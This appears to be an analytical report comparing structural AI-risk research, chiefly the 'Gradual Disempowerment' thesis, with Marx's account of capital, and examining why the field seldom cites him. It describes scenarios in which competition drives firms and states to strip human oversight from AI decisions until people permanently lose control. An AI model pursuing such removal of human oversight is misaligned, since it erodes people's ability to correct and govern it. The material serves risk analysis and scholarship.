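# Why AI safety research rarely cites Marx

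## Structural AI risk and Marx's account of capital in outline

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field studies structural AI risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. These researchers worry that competition among firms and states could take economies, governments and cultures out of human control without any AI planning it. They seldom mention Karl Marx, the nineteenth-century German philosopher and revolutionary, although he described capital in similar terms, as something people made that expands without limit and that even its owners have to serve.

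### The field and the communities behind it

AI safety is narrower in practice than in the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes studies of algorithmic bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of wealth and power in private hands. But they find that people in the field often treat such work as marginal or as outside AI safety altogether, and describe the field's goal as averting catastrophe from future systems. They add that where a discipline draws its boundaries affects what its members expect one another to read. This is relevant to Marx because readers would most expect to find him in research on private wealth and power, which mostly falls outside the field as practiced.

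The field also grew up largely outside universities. The AI news outlet Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, traces modern work on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Readers of his essays gathered on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well, and later also around the blog Slate Star Codex, where Scott Alexander used the name Moloch for the force that seems to make competitors sacrifice what they value. These writers and readers are known as the rationalist community. Much early thinking about AI safety appeared in their posts, and some alignment researchers still publish there first. This habit has drawbacks, and Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

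AI safety research got much of its money and staff from effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with the resources available. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott write that its advocates include prominent technology entrepreneurs and philosophers, and that its members categorise, rank and measure causes before they give. Early members mostly paid for malaria nets and deworming or donated kidneys. The movement now lists existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, among its top concerns. Its best-known funder, Open Philanthropy, recently renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, counted more than $205 million in the funder's grants for work on transformative AI since January 2024.

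*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that these overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a more recent "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's history and finds that the share concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share concerning technical safety rose to about 60%. So an argument about the fate of whole economies now probably reaches mostly engineers and experimenters.

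### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for example by spreading faked video to disrupt an election. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who did the harm or the machine that failed. They proposed also examining how a technology shapes the situation in which people make their decisions, which they called a structural perspective.

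Their main illustration is the First World War, which Europe's railways helped to cause, according to one prominent but still debated interpretation. Mobilisation by rail ran on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves ended up in a general war, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

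"Accident" or "misuse" describes a harm well enough if a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented it. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same no matter which person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

They trace the influence in both directions. AI can change the structure, and one of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A state feels secure if it knows some of its missiles would survive a first strike. If AI helped a rival find hidden missiles and submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The war that followed might involve no AI weapons. They also mention the labour market, where AI may make it more attractive to replace workers with capital.

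Existing structures also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. These pressures make the crash more than a simple accident. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

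Later papers kept using the category. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) used it to argue that AI far short of human-level intelligence could already make an existential catastrophe more likely by shifting power among states, companies and citizens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, lists structural risks as one of four areas, next to misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It defines them as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper then sets structural risks aside, on the grounds that they often call for new norms or institutions and that an AI developer can do much less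 about them than about its own models.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the argument that comes closest to Marx. It gives two reasons why large social systems such as economies, cultures and states stay roughly in line with what people want. One is explicit control, since citizens vote and consumers choose what to buy. The other is that these systems need people to run them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on their stories and ideas. A government that neglects its population too badly weakens its own tax base and army.

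Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI that can do human work removes this need. Each time employers or officials make the reasonable decision to replace people with cheaper and better machines, they depend less on human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or represented. Explicit control also weakens, since people without wages have less to spend and less to withhold. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Losses in one domain also lead to losses in others, because economic power buys political influence and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to command resources or influence events, which they count as an existential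 catastrophe.

The hypothesis differs from most earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe in that it does not require an AI to seize power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places it in a new class of gradual scenarios, and criticises the class for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part unconvincing as it stands, since a small fraction of people would still own capital and draw a large income from it after wages had ended. This objection is fair as regards the owners, but it gives less reason to doubt that everyone else would be disempowered. The owners would also still rely on states to enforce their property rights, and those states would need people less than before.

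### Marx and the circuit of capital

Marx (1818–1883) wrote the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 with Friedrich Engels and published the first volume of his main work, *Das Kapital*, in 1867. Engels published the second and third volumes after Marx's death. Marx held that class struggle drives history and that capitalism rests on the exploitation of workers. He also wanted to explain why the system is hard to see and steer. *The Enduring Influence of Marx's Masterpiece* (Brown, 2024) describes the system Marx studied as "human made yet beyond human control", a form of domination that even the wealthy and powerful cannot control.

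Marx's explanation starts from two ways of using money. In *Capital Volume One*, he imagines a peasant who sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. He writes this as C–M–C, where C stands for commodities (goods for sale) and M for money. The peasant sells in order to buy something to wear, so the need for clothes limits the sequence.

A merchant does the reverse. He buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. The sequence now begins and ends with money, and one sum of money differs from another only in size, so the exercise has a point only if the second sum is larger. Marx therefore writes it as M–C–M′, where

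M′ = M + ΔM

and he calls the increment ΔM, here £10, surplus-value. The merchant's £110 is in exactly the same position as the £100 was. It is a limited sum that could be larger, and there is as much reason to send it round again as there was the first time. If he spends it on himself or locks it in a chest, it stops being capital. Capital in Marx's sense is thus money or goods in a particular movement, together with the social relations that make this expansion "an end in itself". He did not claim the contrast as wholly his own: a long footnote credits Aristotle, who had already set household management, which has a natural limit, against money-making, which has none.

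Trading cotton does not explain where the extra money comes from in an economy as a whole, since one trader's gain is another's loss. *Capital Volume II* gives the fuller circuit, M–C…P…C′–M′. A capitalist first buys materials, machines and people's capacity to work. Production (P) turns these into goods worth more than what went into them, and the capitalist sells the goods for more money than he spent. Marx attributes the gain to living labour, his term for work that people are doing now, as opposed to past work stored in machines and materials. He argues that workers add more value in a day than their wages cover, and the capitalist keeps the difference. Most economists today reject the theory of value behind this explanation, but the circuit still describes well enough what a firm does with its money, whatever the source of profit.

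Marx also defines the capitalist by his role in this circuit, without assuming that he is unusually greedy. A person is a capitalist only so far as his motive is the growth of his money, and to that extent Marx calls him "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will".

In the same chapter Marx calls value in this movement an "automatic subject" (*automatisches Subjekt*). The older English translation has "an automatically active character"; Ben Fowkes's later version restores Marx's phrase. In Marx's account, money turns into cotton and cotton back into money, so neither lasts through the process, but the value that takes each form in turn lasts and grows. German philosophers used "subject" for whatever persists through its own changes and brings them about. Marx gives that role to value, although one would expect the merchant to have it.

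Scholars disagree about how literally Marx meant this. Micaloni (2024) writes in *Automatic subject* that the analogy has become a common assumption in recent critical writing on Marx. Rebecca Carson, in Animate Assembly's *Capital*, reads capital's independence as an appearance that hides the real social relations. In her account, people do all the work that makes value grow, but it seems to grow by itself. Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt"*, insists that Marx chose the word deliberately, and not as metaphor or irony. He takes it as an allusion to Hegel, who held that the true is subject as well as substance, and thinks Marx turned the idea around, so that what Hegel called the true became the false. Capital doesn't need a mind or a plan on either reading, and neither does the economy in "Gradual Disempowerment".

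Why, then, do researchers who describe a system of this kind so seldom name Marx? There are four candidate explanations:

- Independent invention: they reached the idea from other sources, without taking it from him.
- Political coding: among rationalists and effective altruists his name works as the badge of a political side, and citing him would signal membership.
- Audience management: they know the resemblance but leave his name out because policymakers, funders or colleagues would react badly to it.
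- Real theoretical difference: the two accounts diverge so far beneath the surface that he has little to offer this research.

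## How both accounts describe a system that nobody controls

The lack of citations to Marx needs explaining only if the two accounts resemble each other. Both describe a system in which people act on ordinary motives and together produce an outcome most of them would have refused. Firms pursue a goal narrower than human welfare, those that depart from that goal lose out to competitors, those that comply grow by reinvesting their profits, and economic power spreads into politics and culture. Marx works out most of this in two long chapters of *Capital*, on the working day and on machinery, which draw heavily on the reports of English factory inspectors. The two accounts agree much more closely on some of these steps than on others, and part of the agreement would hold between any two theories of competition.

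### A goal narrower than human welfare

In the chapter on the working day, Marx gives capital "one single life impulse", the creation of surplus-value, and asks how long a working day this goal implies. The rules of exchange set no limit. An employer who has bought a day's work may use it to the full, like any other buyer, and a worker may object that the employer is using up his ability to work. In Marx's example, a man who could work for thirty years but is worn out by overwork in ten gives up three days of strength for each day's pay. Marx writes that the two sides have equal rights and that force decides between them.

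Marx compares societies to show that the goal matters, not just the employer's character. Where people produce mainly for use, their wants limit how much extra work anyone extracts. In antiquity, Marx says, masters worked people to death chiefly in gold and silver mines, where the product was money itself. He thought slavery in the American South became far more murderous once cotton exports were vital to the slave states, and owners sometimes planned on working a person to death in seven years. Few historians would accept his view that slavery there was milder before that. Still, the comparison shows what he means by a goal without limit, since the world market can't be filled the way a plantation's own stores can.

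Kulveit and colleagues also treat human benefit as a by-product. In their example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and the customer buys it with money he has mainly because he works. They add that consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Markets themselves have "no inherent ethical prohibitions". Once AI had taken over the work, GDP could keep growing while almost all economic activity went into computing infrastructure and calculations that served no human purpose.

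Marx put the same relation more abstractly in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. He writes that large-scale industry makes a product only as a carrier of value, and that the product's usefulness is merely a condition for that. A mill has to spin yarn that somebody will buy, but it would spin something else, or nothing, if that paid better.

Both accounts hold that the system serves people only incidentally, but they disagree about the present. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls today's economy fairly well aligned with what people want, while Marx thought the economy was already wearing people out. They also describe different goals. Marx has a single quantity that grows without end, whereas in "Gradual Disempowerment" the economy rewards profit, competition among states rewards advantage over rivals, and culture rewards whatever spreads best. Economists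 of every school would grant that firms seek profit and not welfare. Marx's distinctive claim is that no amount of profit is ever enough, but the AI argument doesn't need that claim, because a firm content with a fixed profit would still have reason to replace its staff if machines became cheap enough.

### Competition and the firm that holds back

The pressure on a single firm is easiest to see in an invented example. Two firms use AI to decide on prices, purchases and investments. Each can keep a rule that a person must approve every decision, or drop it. Approval takes time, so a firm that drops the rule wins business from one that keeps it. Their yearly profits, in millions, are:

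| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps approval** | A 8, B 8 | A 3, B 10 |
| **Firm A drops approval** | A 10, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

If B keeps approval, A makes 8 by keeping it too and 10 by dropping it. If B drops approval, A makes 3 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. A makes more by dropping approval in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both drop it and make 6 each. They would have made 8 each if both had kept it. Neither has gained customers from the other, and both now bear the cost of mistakes that a person would have caught. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

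If the firms only promise each other to keep approval, each can still gain 2 by dropping it. A penalty of more than 3 for dropping it solves the problem, because each firm then does better by keeping approval, whatever the other does. Neither firm incurs the penalty, and both return to 8. They therefore have good reason to ask for a law that restricts them both.

Kulveit and colleagues make the corresponding claim without numbers. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resources. A company that kept strict human oversight would then probably be at a significant disadvantage, and might be unable to compete. They think regulation widens the gap, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while using AI systems brings few such costs. They apply the same reasoning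 to states, which may feel compelled to hand defence and economic planning to AI because rivals are doing so.

The table also fits Marx's subject if the choice is between a ten-hour and a twelve-hour working day. Two cotton mills earn 8 each if both stop at ten hours. If only one runs for twelve, it gets more yarn out of the same building and machines and undercuts the other, so it earns 10 and the other earns 3. If both run for twelve, the extra yarn pushes down the price, their workers wear out sooner, and each mill earns 6.

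Marx found employers who described their position in similar terms. Messrs. Cooksley, nail and chain makers in Bristol, had voluntarily adopted the hours of the Factory Acts. They complained that other works enticed their boys to keep working after six in the evening, using up strength the Cooksleys thought should have been theirs. J. Simpson, who made paper boxes in London, told a government commission that he felt restless at night after closing because others might be working later and taking his orders. He said he would sign any petition for a law.

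Other employers did petition for legislation on children's work. Marx reports in a footnote that 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, did so early in 1863. They deplored the existing conditions but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. In 1871, cotton manufacturers in Blackburn voluntarily agreed to shorten hours for a fixed period because cotton had become expensive, and the result was what the table would predict. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand at the small employers' expense. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

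Marx concludes that none of this depends on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. Free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on him as "external coercive laws". A capitalist who obeys them acts as capital's agent, whatever his private preferences. Later readers call this impersonal domination, because the compulsion comes from no one in particular.

Marx also explains why the mills end up worse off together. Workers who die young cost more to replace, so mill-owners as a group would seem to benefit from a normal working day. But an individual mill-owner doesn't bear that cost as long as new workers keep arriving from the countryside and from Ireland. Marx compares him to an investor in a stock-market swindle, who knows the crash will come and hopes it will fall on his neighbour.

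The employers' statements are imperfect evidence, because large potteries had something to gain from a law that small workshops would struggle to obey. Marx observes that the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small masters. That motive is less likely to explain Blackburn, where the small employers wanted the law.

A more serious doubt is whether firms judged the payoffs correctly. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day at his two mills in Preston from twelve hours to eleven. Marx reports that after about a year Gardner was getting the same output at the same cost. Weekly wages in the weaving room, where nothing else had changed, rose slightly, from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d., and the mills saved an hour's coal and gas each day. Almost all other mill-owners had said this was impossible. Pottery owners also objected to shorter hours, but their objections vanished within sixteen months of coming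 under the Factory Act in 1864. Costs did not rise and exports grew. Marx thought this happened because people worked harder in the shorter day and employers improved their methods. If he is right, some firms thought competition was forcing long hours on them when it wasn't.

The same could be true of human approval. A firm would keep it without a law if unapproved decisions led to errors, lawsuits and lost customers that cost the firm more than 3. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that oversight will be a handicap but does not measure the size of that handicap, on which the conclusion depends heavily.

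At this step the two accounts are nearly the same argument. This is weaker evidence of a special connection than it looks, because the table doesn't refer to wages, surplus-value or AI, and would apply equally well to two fishing fleets or two states building up their armies. Marx does add that competition *brings out* laws that capital already contains. In the table, the pressure comes entirely from the other firm. On Marx's wording, a firm without rivals would still have a motive to lengthen the working day, though nobody would punish it for failing to.

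### Automatic machinery and its human attendants

The firms in the example are removing a human check on a process that otherwise runs by itself. Marx described such a process in a passage of the *Grundrisse* from early 1858, which later editors named the "Fragment on Machines". *Marx against Marx* argues that "Fragment on Machinery" would be a better name, because Marx is describing an automatic system that replaces hand tools and simple devices.

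Marx begins with the tool, which a craftsman moves with his own strength and skill, so the result depends on him. In an automatic system of machinery, the skill has passed into the machine, and the worker only supervises and guards against interruptions. The *Grundrisse* describes the whole system as driven by "a moving power that moves itself", with the workers as its "conscious linkages". They don't understand the science that makes it run, and they experience it as a power belonging to the machine. The machinery, no longer the people, holds the process together. A few pages later, Marx describes the human being as standing beside production as its "watchman and regulator".

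*Capital* returns to this picture in the chapter on machinery, where Marx quotes two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, who admired it. In the first, workers of many kinds tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton, and both people and machines are organs subordinate to its moving force. Marx says the first description fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits only its use by capital. He did not think automation in itself puts people under the control of what they have built.

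The two accounts use some similar language. Marx writes that the automaton, because it is capital, strives to minimise the resistance of "that repellent yet elastic natural barrier, man". The motive is the owner's, as one of Marx's examples shows. After long strikes by engineering workers in 1851, the inventor James Nasmyth introduced self-acting tools, cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and increased his profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in the same way once employers can turn to AI. In their most extreme scenario for the state, officials come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk, and remove it from some critical processes altogether.

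Direct labour becomes subordinate in the *Grundrisse* but remains indispensable, whereas "Gradual Disempowerment" supposes that firms can do without even the watchman. This difference bears on everything Marx says about labour. The Fragment also ends hopefully. Marx expected that, as wealth came to depend more on science than on hours worked, production based on exchange value would break down and free time would grow for everyone. Heinrich argues in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’* that the passage contains a misconception which Marx overcame in *Capital*, and this is a reason not to rely much on the Fragment's forecast. Its account of automatic machinery is safer to rely on, because Marx kept its main points in *Capital*.

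### Reinvestment and the firms that comply

Competition need not bankrupt a firm that holds back. It may simply leave it small. Suppose, again as an invention, that two firms start with capital of 100 each and reinvest everything they earn. One has dropped human approval and earns 10% a year; the other has kept it and earns 5%. After 20 years they have

100 × 1.10²⁰ ≈ 673 and 100 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 265.

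The slower firm, where a person approves decisions, has more than doubled in size, and its managers may feel they have done well. But its share of the two firms' combined capital has fallen from 50% to 28%, and after 40 years it would be about 13%. Human approval therefore covers a shrinking part of the economy, even though neither firm has changed its policy.

Marx calls the process accumulation. In *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, the twenty-fourth chapter of *Capital*, he defines it as turning surplus-value back into capital. In his example, a spinner spends £8,000 on cotton, machinery and the like and £2,000 on wages. If he ends the year with £12,000 and invests the extra £2,000 in the same proportions, it brings in £400 the following year, which he can invest in turn. Marx distinguishes this growth from centralisation, in which large capitals beat or absorb small ones because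 the large ones can sell at lower prices. The slower firm in the example suffers only from accumulation, whereas centralisation would put it out of business.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between the relative and absolute disempowerment of people. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic influence falls, as the slower firm's does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying goods that only people want.

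Marx cites figures for the British cotton industry as evidence of concentration. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of factories fell from 2,887 to 2,549, while the number of spindles rose by about 1.6 million and the number of workers fell by about 50,000. The average factory went from roughly 10,500 spindles to 12,600. He takes this to mean that fewer capitalists now held more productive machinery. But the American Civil War had cut off much of the industry's cotton during this period, and a shortage can ruin small firms even without accumulation. The same table shows the number of factories rising from 2,210 to 2,887 between 1857 and 1861, so concentration in this industry evidently didn't proceed at a steady pace.

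The AI account gives more weight to outside investors than to a firm's own profits. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect investors to prefer companies that rely on AI. If people expect a task to be automated soon, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to automate.

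Expectations also matter in Marx, though they work differently. A machine loses value when someone builds a better or cheaper one, even if it is still in perfect order. Marx calculates that a machine that runs sixteen hours a day for seven and a half years passes on the same value as one that runs eight hours a day for fifteen, but the owner recovers his money in half the time. He therefore runs it day and night, fearing that someone will build a better or cheaper one before then.

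The accounts mostly share the arithmetic of compound growth here, which isn't specific to any theory. A biologist would use the same calculation for two strains of bacteria. It also rests on the strong assumption that a gap of five percentage points will last for twenty years. Such gaps rarely do, because competitors copy whatever is profitable. Marx himself says that the exceptional profits from a new machine last only until its use becomes general. But in this case the slower firm would close the gap by dropping human approval, so copying wouldn't preserve it.

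### From the economy into politics and culture

A Ten Hours Act for women and young people came into force in May 1848. Many mill-owners got round it by keeping the mill open for up to fifteen hours and moving people in and out in shifts so complicated that no inspector could tell how long anyone had worked. Marx recounts that when the inspectors went to court, the magistrates were often mill-owners too. A cotton-spinner named Eskrigge had proposed such a scheme, and his inspector had refused it. A few months later another spinner named Robinson, at least a relation of Eskrigge's, was tried in Stockport for using the identical plan. Three of the four magistrates were cotton-spinners, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge at once introduced the system in his own mill.

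The inspector for Lancashire brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in one. By then the Home Secretary, after many petitions from mill-owners, had advised inspectors not to prosecute over shifts unless they had reason to think that somebody had worked too long. A higher court ruled in the mill-owners' favour in February 1850. Marx found a similar arrangement in the 1866 parliamentary committee on mines. Mine-owners sat on the committee and cross-examined the miners who gave evidence. The committee reported in five lines that it had nothing to say and needed more witnesses.

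Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between economy, state and culture as "agnostic to human values", meaning that people can use them to protect human interests or to harm them. Their main historical case is the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to change both government policy and public attitudes. They also mention that AI companies now have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits.

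A well-meant remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If the state supported people out of the profits of AI, they would be less poor but would depend on the state's payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economy would do less harm only as long as the state acted in people's interest, and the state would have more economic leverage over them.

The accounts differ more on culture. Marx writes mostly about the family. He argues that the factory system destroyed the economic basis of parental authority, and that some parents then used their remaining authority to sell their children's labour. A government commission reported in 1866 that children needed protection from their parents more than from anyone else. In Marx's account, family life changes because work has changed. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that culture has its own selection process, in which ideas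 compete to spread, and that culture, the economy and the state all influence one another. For example, a movement can change the economy, and a state can seize property or control what people read.

A general theory of competition explains spillover less well than the other steps. Textbook models usually take the law as given and describe what firms do within it. A theory of lobbying would cover the mill-owners' petitions and the tobacco campaigns, but spillover is the more specific claim that losses of human influence in one system cause further losses in the others. Marx offers only parts of that claim.

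Marx's history also includes a successful limit on the working day. Protests in Lancashire and Yorkshire followed the court ruling, and a compromise Act of August 1850 ended the shift system for women and young people. Marx gives two reasons why a state ruled by capitalists and landlords restricted the working day. The workers' movement was a growing threat, and overwork was exhausting the population as greedy farming had exhausted the soil. As evidence of this exhaustion, he cites recurring epidemics and the falling physical standard of army recruits in Germany and France. This is the closest he comes to the central idea of "Gradual Disempowerment", that states look after people partly because they need them. If AI could do the work and the fighting, a government would lose that reason to limit the working day, and strikes would put less pressure on it.

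## How rarely the field cites Marx

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 1990 book by the American sociologist Charles Tilly when they argue that states look after people partly because they need them. Their paper never mentions Marx. One paper can't show that the whole field ignores him, and even if the field does, that needs a special explanation only if researchers in neighbouring fields cite him more often.

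### Three levels of citation

A text can use an earlier author in a passing adjective or in several pages of argument, so it helps to separate three levels:

- **Named:** the text contains his name or a word made from it, such as "Marxist".
- **Listed:** the reference list contains something he wrote.
- **Discussed:** the text states something he argued and then uses or disputes it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" has an example of each, though with authors other than Marx. It mentions "Malthusian dynamics" but its reference list includes nothing by Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population growth keeps people near subsistence. It cites a 1984 book by the sociologist Anthony Giddens once, in brackets, after a general remark about social systems. Tilly is the only one of the three whose argument the paper uses, summarizing it in a sentence and then building on it.

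The table applies these levels to five texts, two of which this report has not yet introduced. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) surveys AI risks and is intended as a textbook chapter. A "no" applies only to the part of the text listed in the second column.

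| Text | Part checked | Named | Listed | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Whole text | No | No | No |
| *Why do we need social singularity?* | Main text | Yes | Yes, cited in the text | Briefly, on class conflict |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | First third | No | Unknown | No |
| Grey and Segerie | Opening sections | No | Unknown | No |
| Critch and Krueger | Introduction | No | Unknown | No |

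The last two rows are weak evidence. Critch and Krueger discuss development races and the economic displacement of humans in later chapters, and Grey and Segerie also leave mass unemployment and the concentration of power until later. Marx would be more likely to appear in those discussions than in an introduction. The result for Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen is a little more informative, because in the first third of their paper they discuss the power of technology companies over states and warn that profit-driven decisions often conflict with the interests of society.

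Five other works belong in this table but have not been checked for citations of Marx: Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019), Critch and Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks (2023), Hendrycks's paper on natural selection among AIs (2023), Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk (2024) and Dafoe's article on technological determinism (2015). Kulveit and colleagues summarise all five without mentioning Marx, but each summary is only a few lines long, so the works themselves may still cite him. Dafoe's article is the most important to check, because Marx is a standard reference in debates about whether technology determines history.

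The premise therefore holds firmly for one paper, the one whose argument is closest to Marx's. It is plausible for the field as a whole, but five hand-picked texts can't show how often researchers cite Marx, and there seems to be no published count.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, is the only text in the table that cites Marx. It mentions in a single paragraph that he expected workers and capitalists to come into conflict, and that his theory then helped to mobilise people. It doesn't use his account of capital as a process that escapes its owners' control. It criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, for drawing on sociology, economics, political science and history "only superficially", and for leaving out theories of conflict in particular. If that criticism is right, they omit much relevant work besides Marx's.

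Marx could also have influenced papers that don't name him. Giddens published a long critique of Marx's theory of history in 1981, three years before the book of his that Kulveit and colleagues list. An idea could pass from Marx to the field through a writer like Giddens, and a count of names would miss it.

### How often economists cite him

Much of the argument about structural AI risk is economic, so economists are the obvious comparison. The best evidence would be recent counts of references to Marx in economics and sociology journals, but the closest available figures are more than a century old.

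Magness and Makovi (2023), in *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, counted mentions of several thinkers in academic journals before 1917. In the three economics journals they searched (the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Economic Journal* and the *Journal of Political Economy*), they found 92 mentions of Marx and 453 of Adam Smith, or about one of Marx for every five of Smith. In the *American Journal of Sociology*, they found 26 mentions of Marx and 59 of Smith, closer to one for every two. Sociologists may already have been more interested in Marx, relative to Smith, than economists were, though 26 mentions in one journal is a small sample.

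University teachers today assign Marx far more in some subjects than in others. Open Syllabus, a database of university reading lists, ranks the texts that teachers assign in each subject. The *Communist Manifesto* ranks fifth in sociology, history and political science, but 49th in philosophy and 192nd in economics, where *Capital* ranks 182nd. These ranks measure what students have to read, and researchers may cite different texts. But the ranks suggest that a researcher is unlikely to have encountered Marx in an economics course.

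In a 2006 survey of American academics that Magness and Makovi cite, 25.5% of sociologists identified as Marxists, compared with 17.6% of social scientists overall.

Apart from any dislike of his politics, economists have a theoretical reason for leaving Marx out. He tied his theory of profit to the view that labour determines the value of goods. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons and Carl Menger proposed that value depends on what buyers would give for one more unit, and most economists came to agree over the following decades. In his influential 1890 textbook, Alfred Marshall accused Marx of assuming what he was trying to prove. By 1962 Paul Samuelson could tell the American Economic Association that Marx, as a pure theorist, was "a minor post-Ricardian", meaning a lesser follower of David Ricardo.

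Accounts differ on how carefully economists considered Marx before rejecting him. Magness and Makovi (2025), in *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic*, write that mainstream economists examined his arguments thoroughly and found them lacking. Yet their earlier article quotes the historian Anthony Brewer, who held that mainstream economists never seriously discussed Marx's ideas. The critiques by Marshall and others make the first account more believable for the late nineteenth century. In either case, economists mainly rejected Marx's theory of value, which the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't need. An AI researcher who learned economics in the usual way would probably have learned that Marx was rejected without hearing about the rest of his ideas.

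Magness and Makovi argue that Marx owes his standing outside economics largely to the Russian Revolution. They combined other authors into a "synthetic" Marx, weighted so that books mentioned the combination about as often as the real Marx before 1917. After 1917, books mentioned the real Marx much more often than the synthetic one. Francis, in *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?*, objects that no mixture of other writers can stand in for Marx, and that readers of the *Journal of Political Economy* already knew him well in the decade before the revolution. He adds that a rising count of mentions is better evidence of fame than of intellectual influence. This last objection seems right, and it applies to any table of citations, including the one above.

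### Economists' habits with everyone else

Economists also cite few people outside their subject, whatever those people's politics. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) reports that 81% of citations in economics journals in 1997 were to other work in economics. The figure for citations within the same field was 59% in political science, 53% in anthropology and 52% in sociology.

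They also compared citations in leading journals from 2000 to 2009. The *American Economic Review* made almost 30,000 citations, and 0.3% of them, or about 90, went to the top 25 sociology journals. The *American Sociological Review* made about 24,000, and 2.3%, or roughly 550, went to the top 25 economics journals. The count excludes citations to books, so it would miss nearly everything Marx wrote.

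Their figures for individual thinkers avoid that problem. Pierre Bourdieu, then the most cited name in American sociology, got one mention in the *American Economic Review* during the decade and 60 in the *American Sociological Review*. Max Weber got four in the economics journal. Fourcade and colleagues give no figure for Marx, but Weber is a useful stand-in. He wrote at length about capitalism but was not a revolutionary, so political hostility can't be the main reason economists hardly mentioned him.

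Fourcade and colleagues suggest several causes. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas many other social scientists study how society forms them. Economists also distrust arguments that nobody has put into a formal model or tested with careful statistics. And they value interdisciplinary work less. In the same 2006 survey, 57% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25% of sociologists. Fewer than half of the economists approached replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

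In January 2025, people argued online about whether economists had "worked through" Smith and Marx. An English professor said that economics couldn't be a real discipline if its members didn't know its history. John Q (2025), in *Should economists know their own history*, replied that the charge was overstated in Smith's case, since every economics student encounters the pin factory and the invisible hand.

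### Is the silence inherited?

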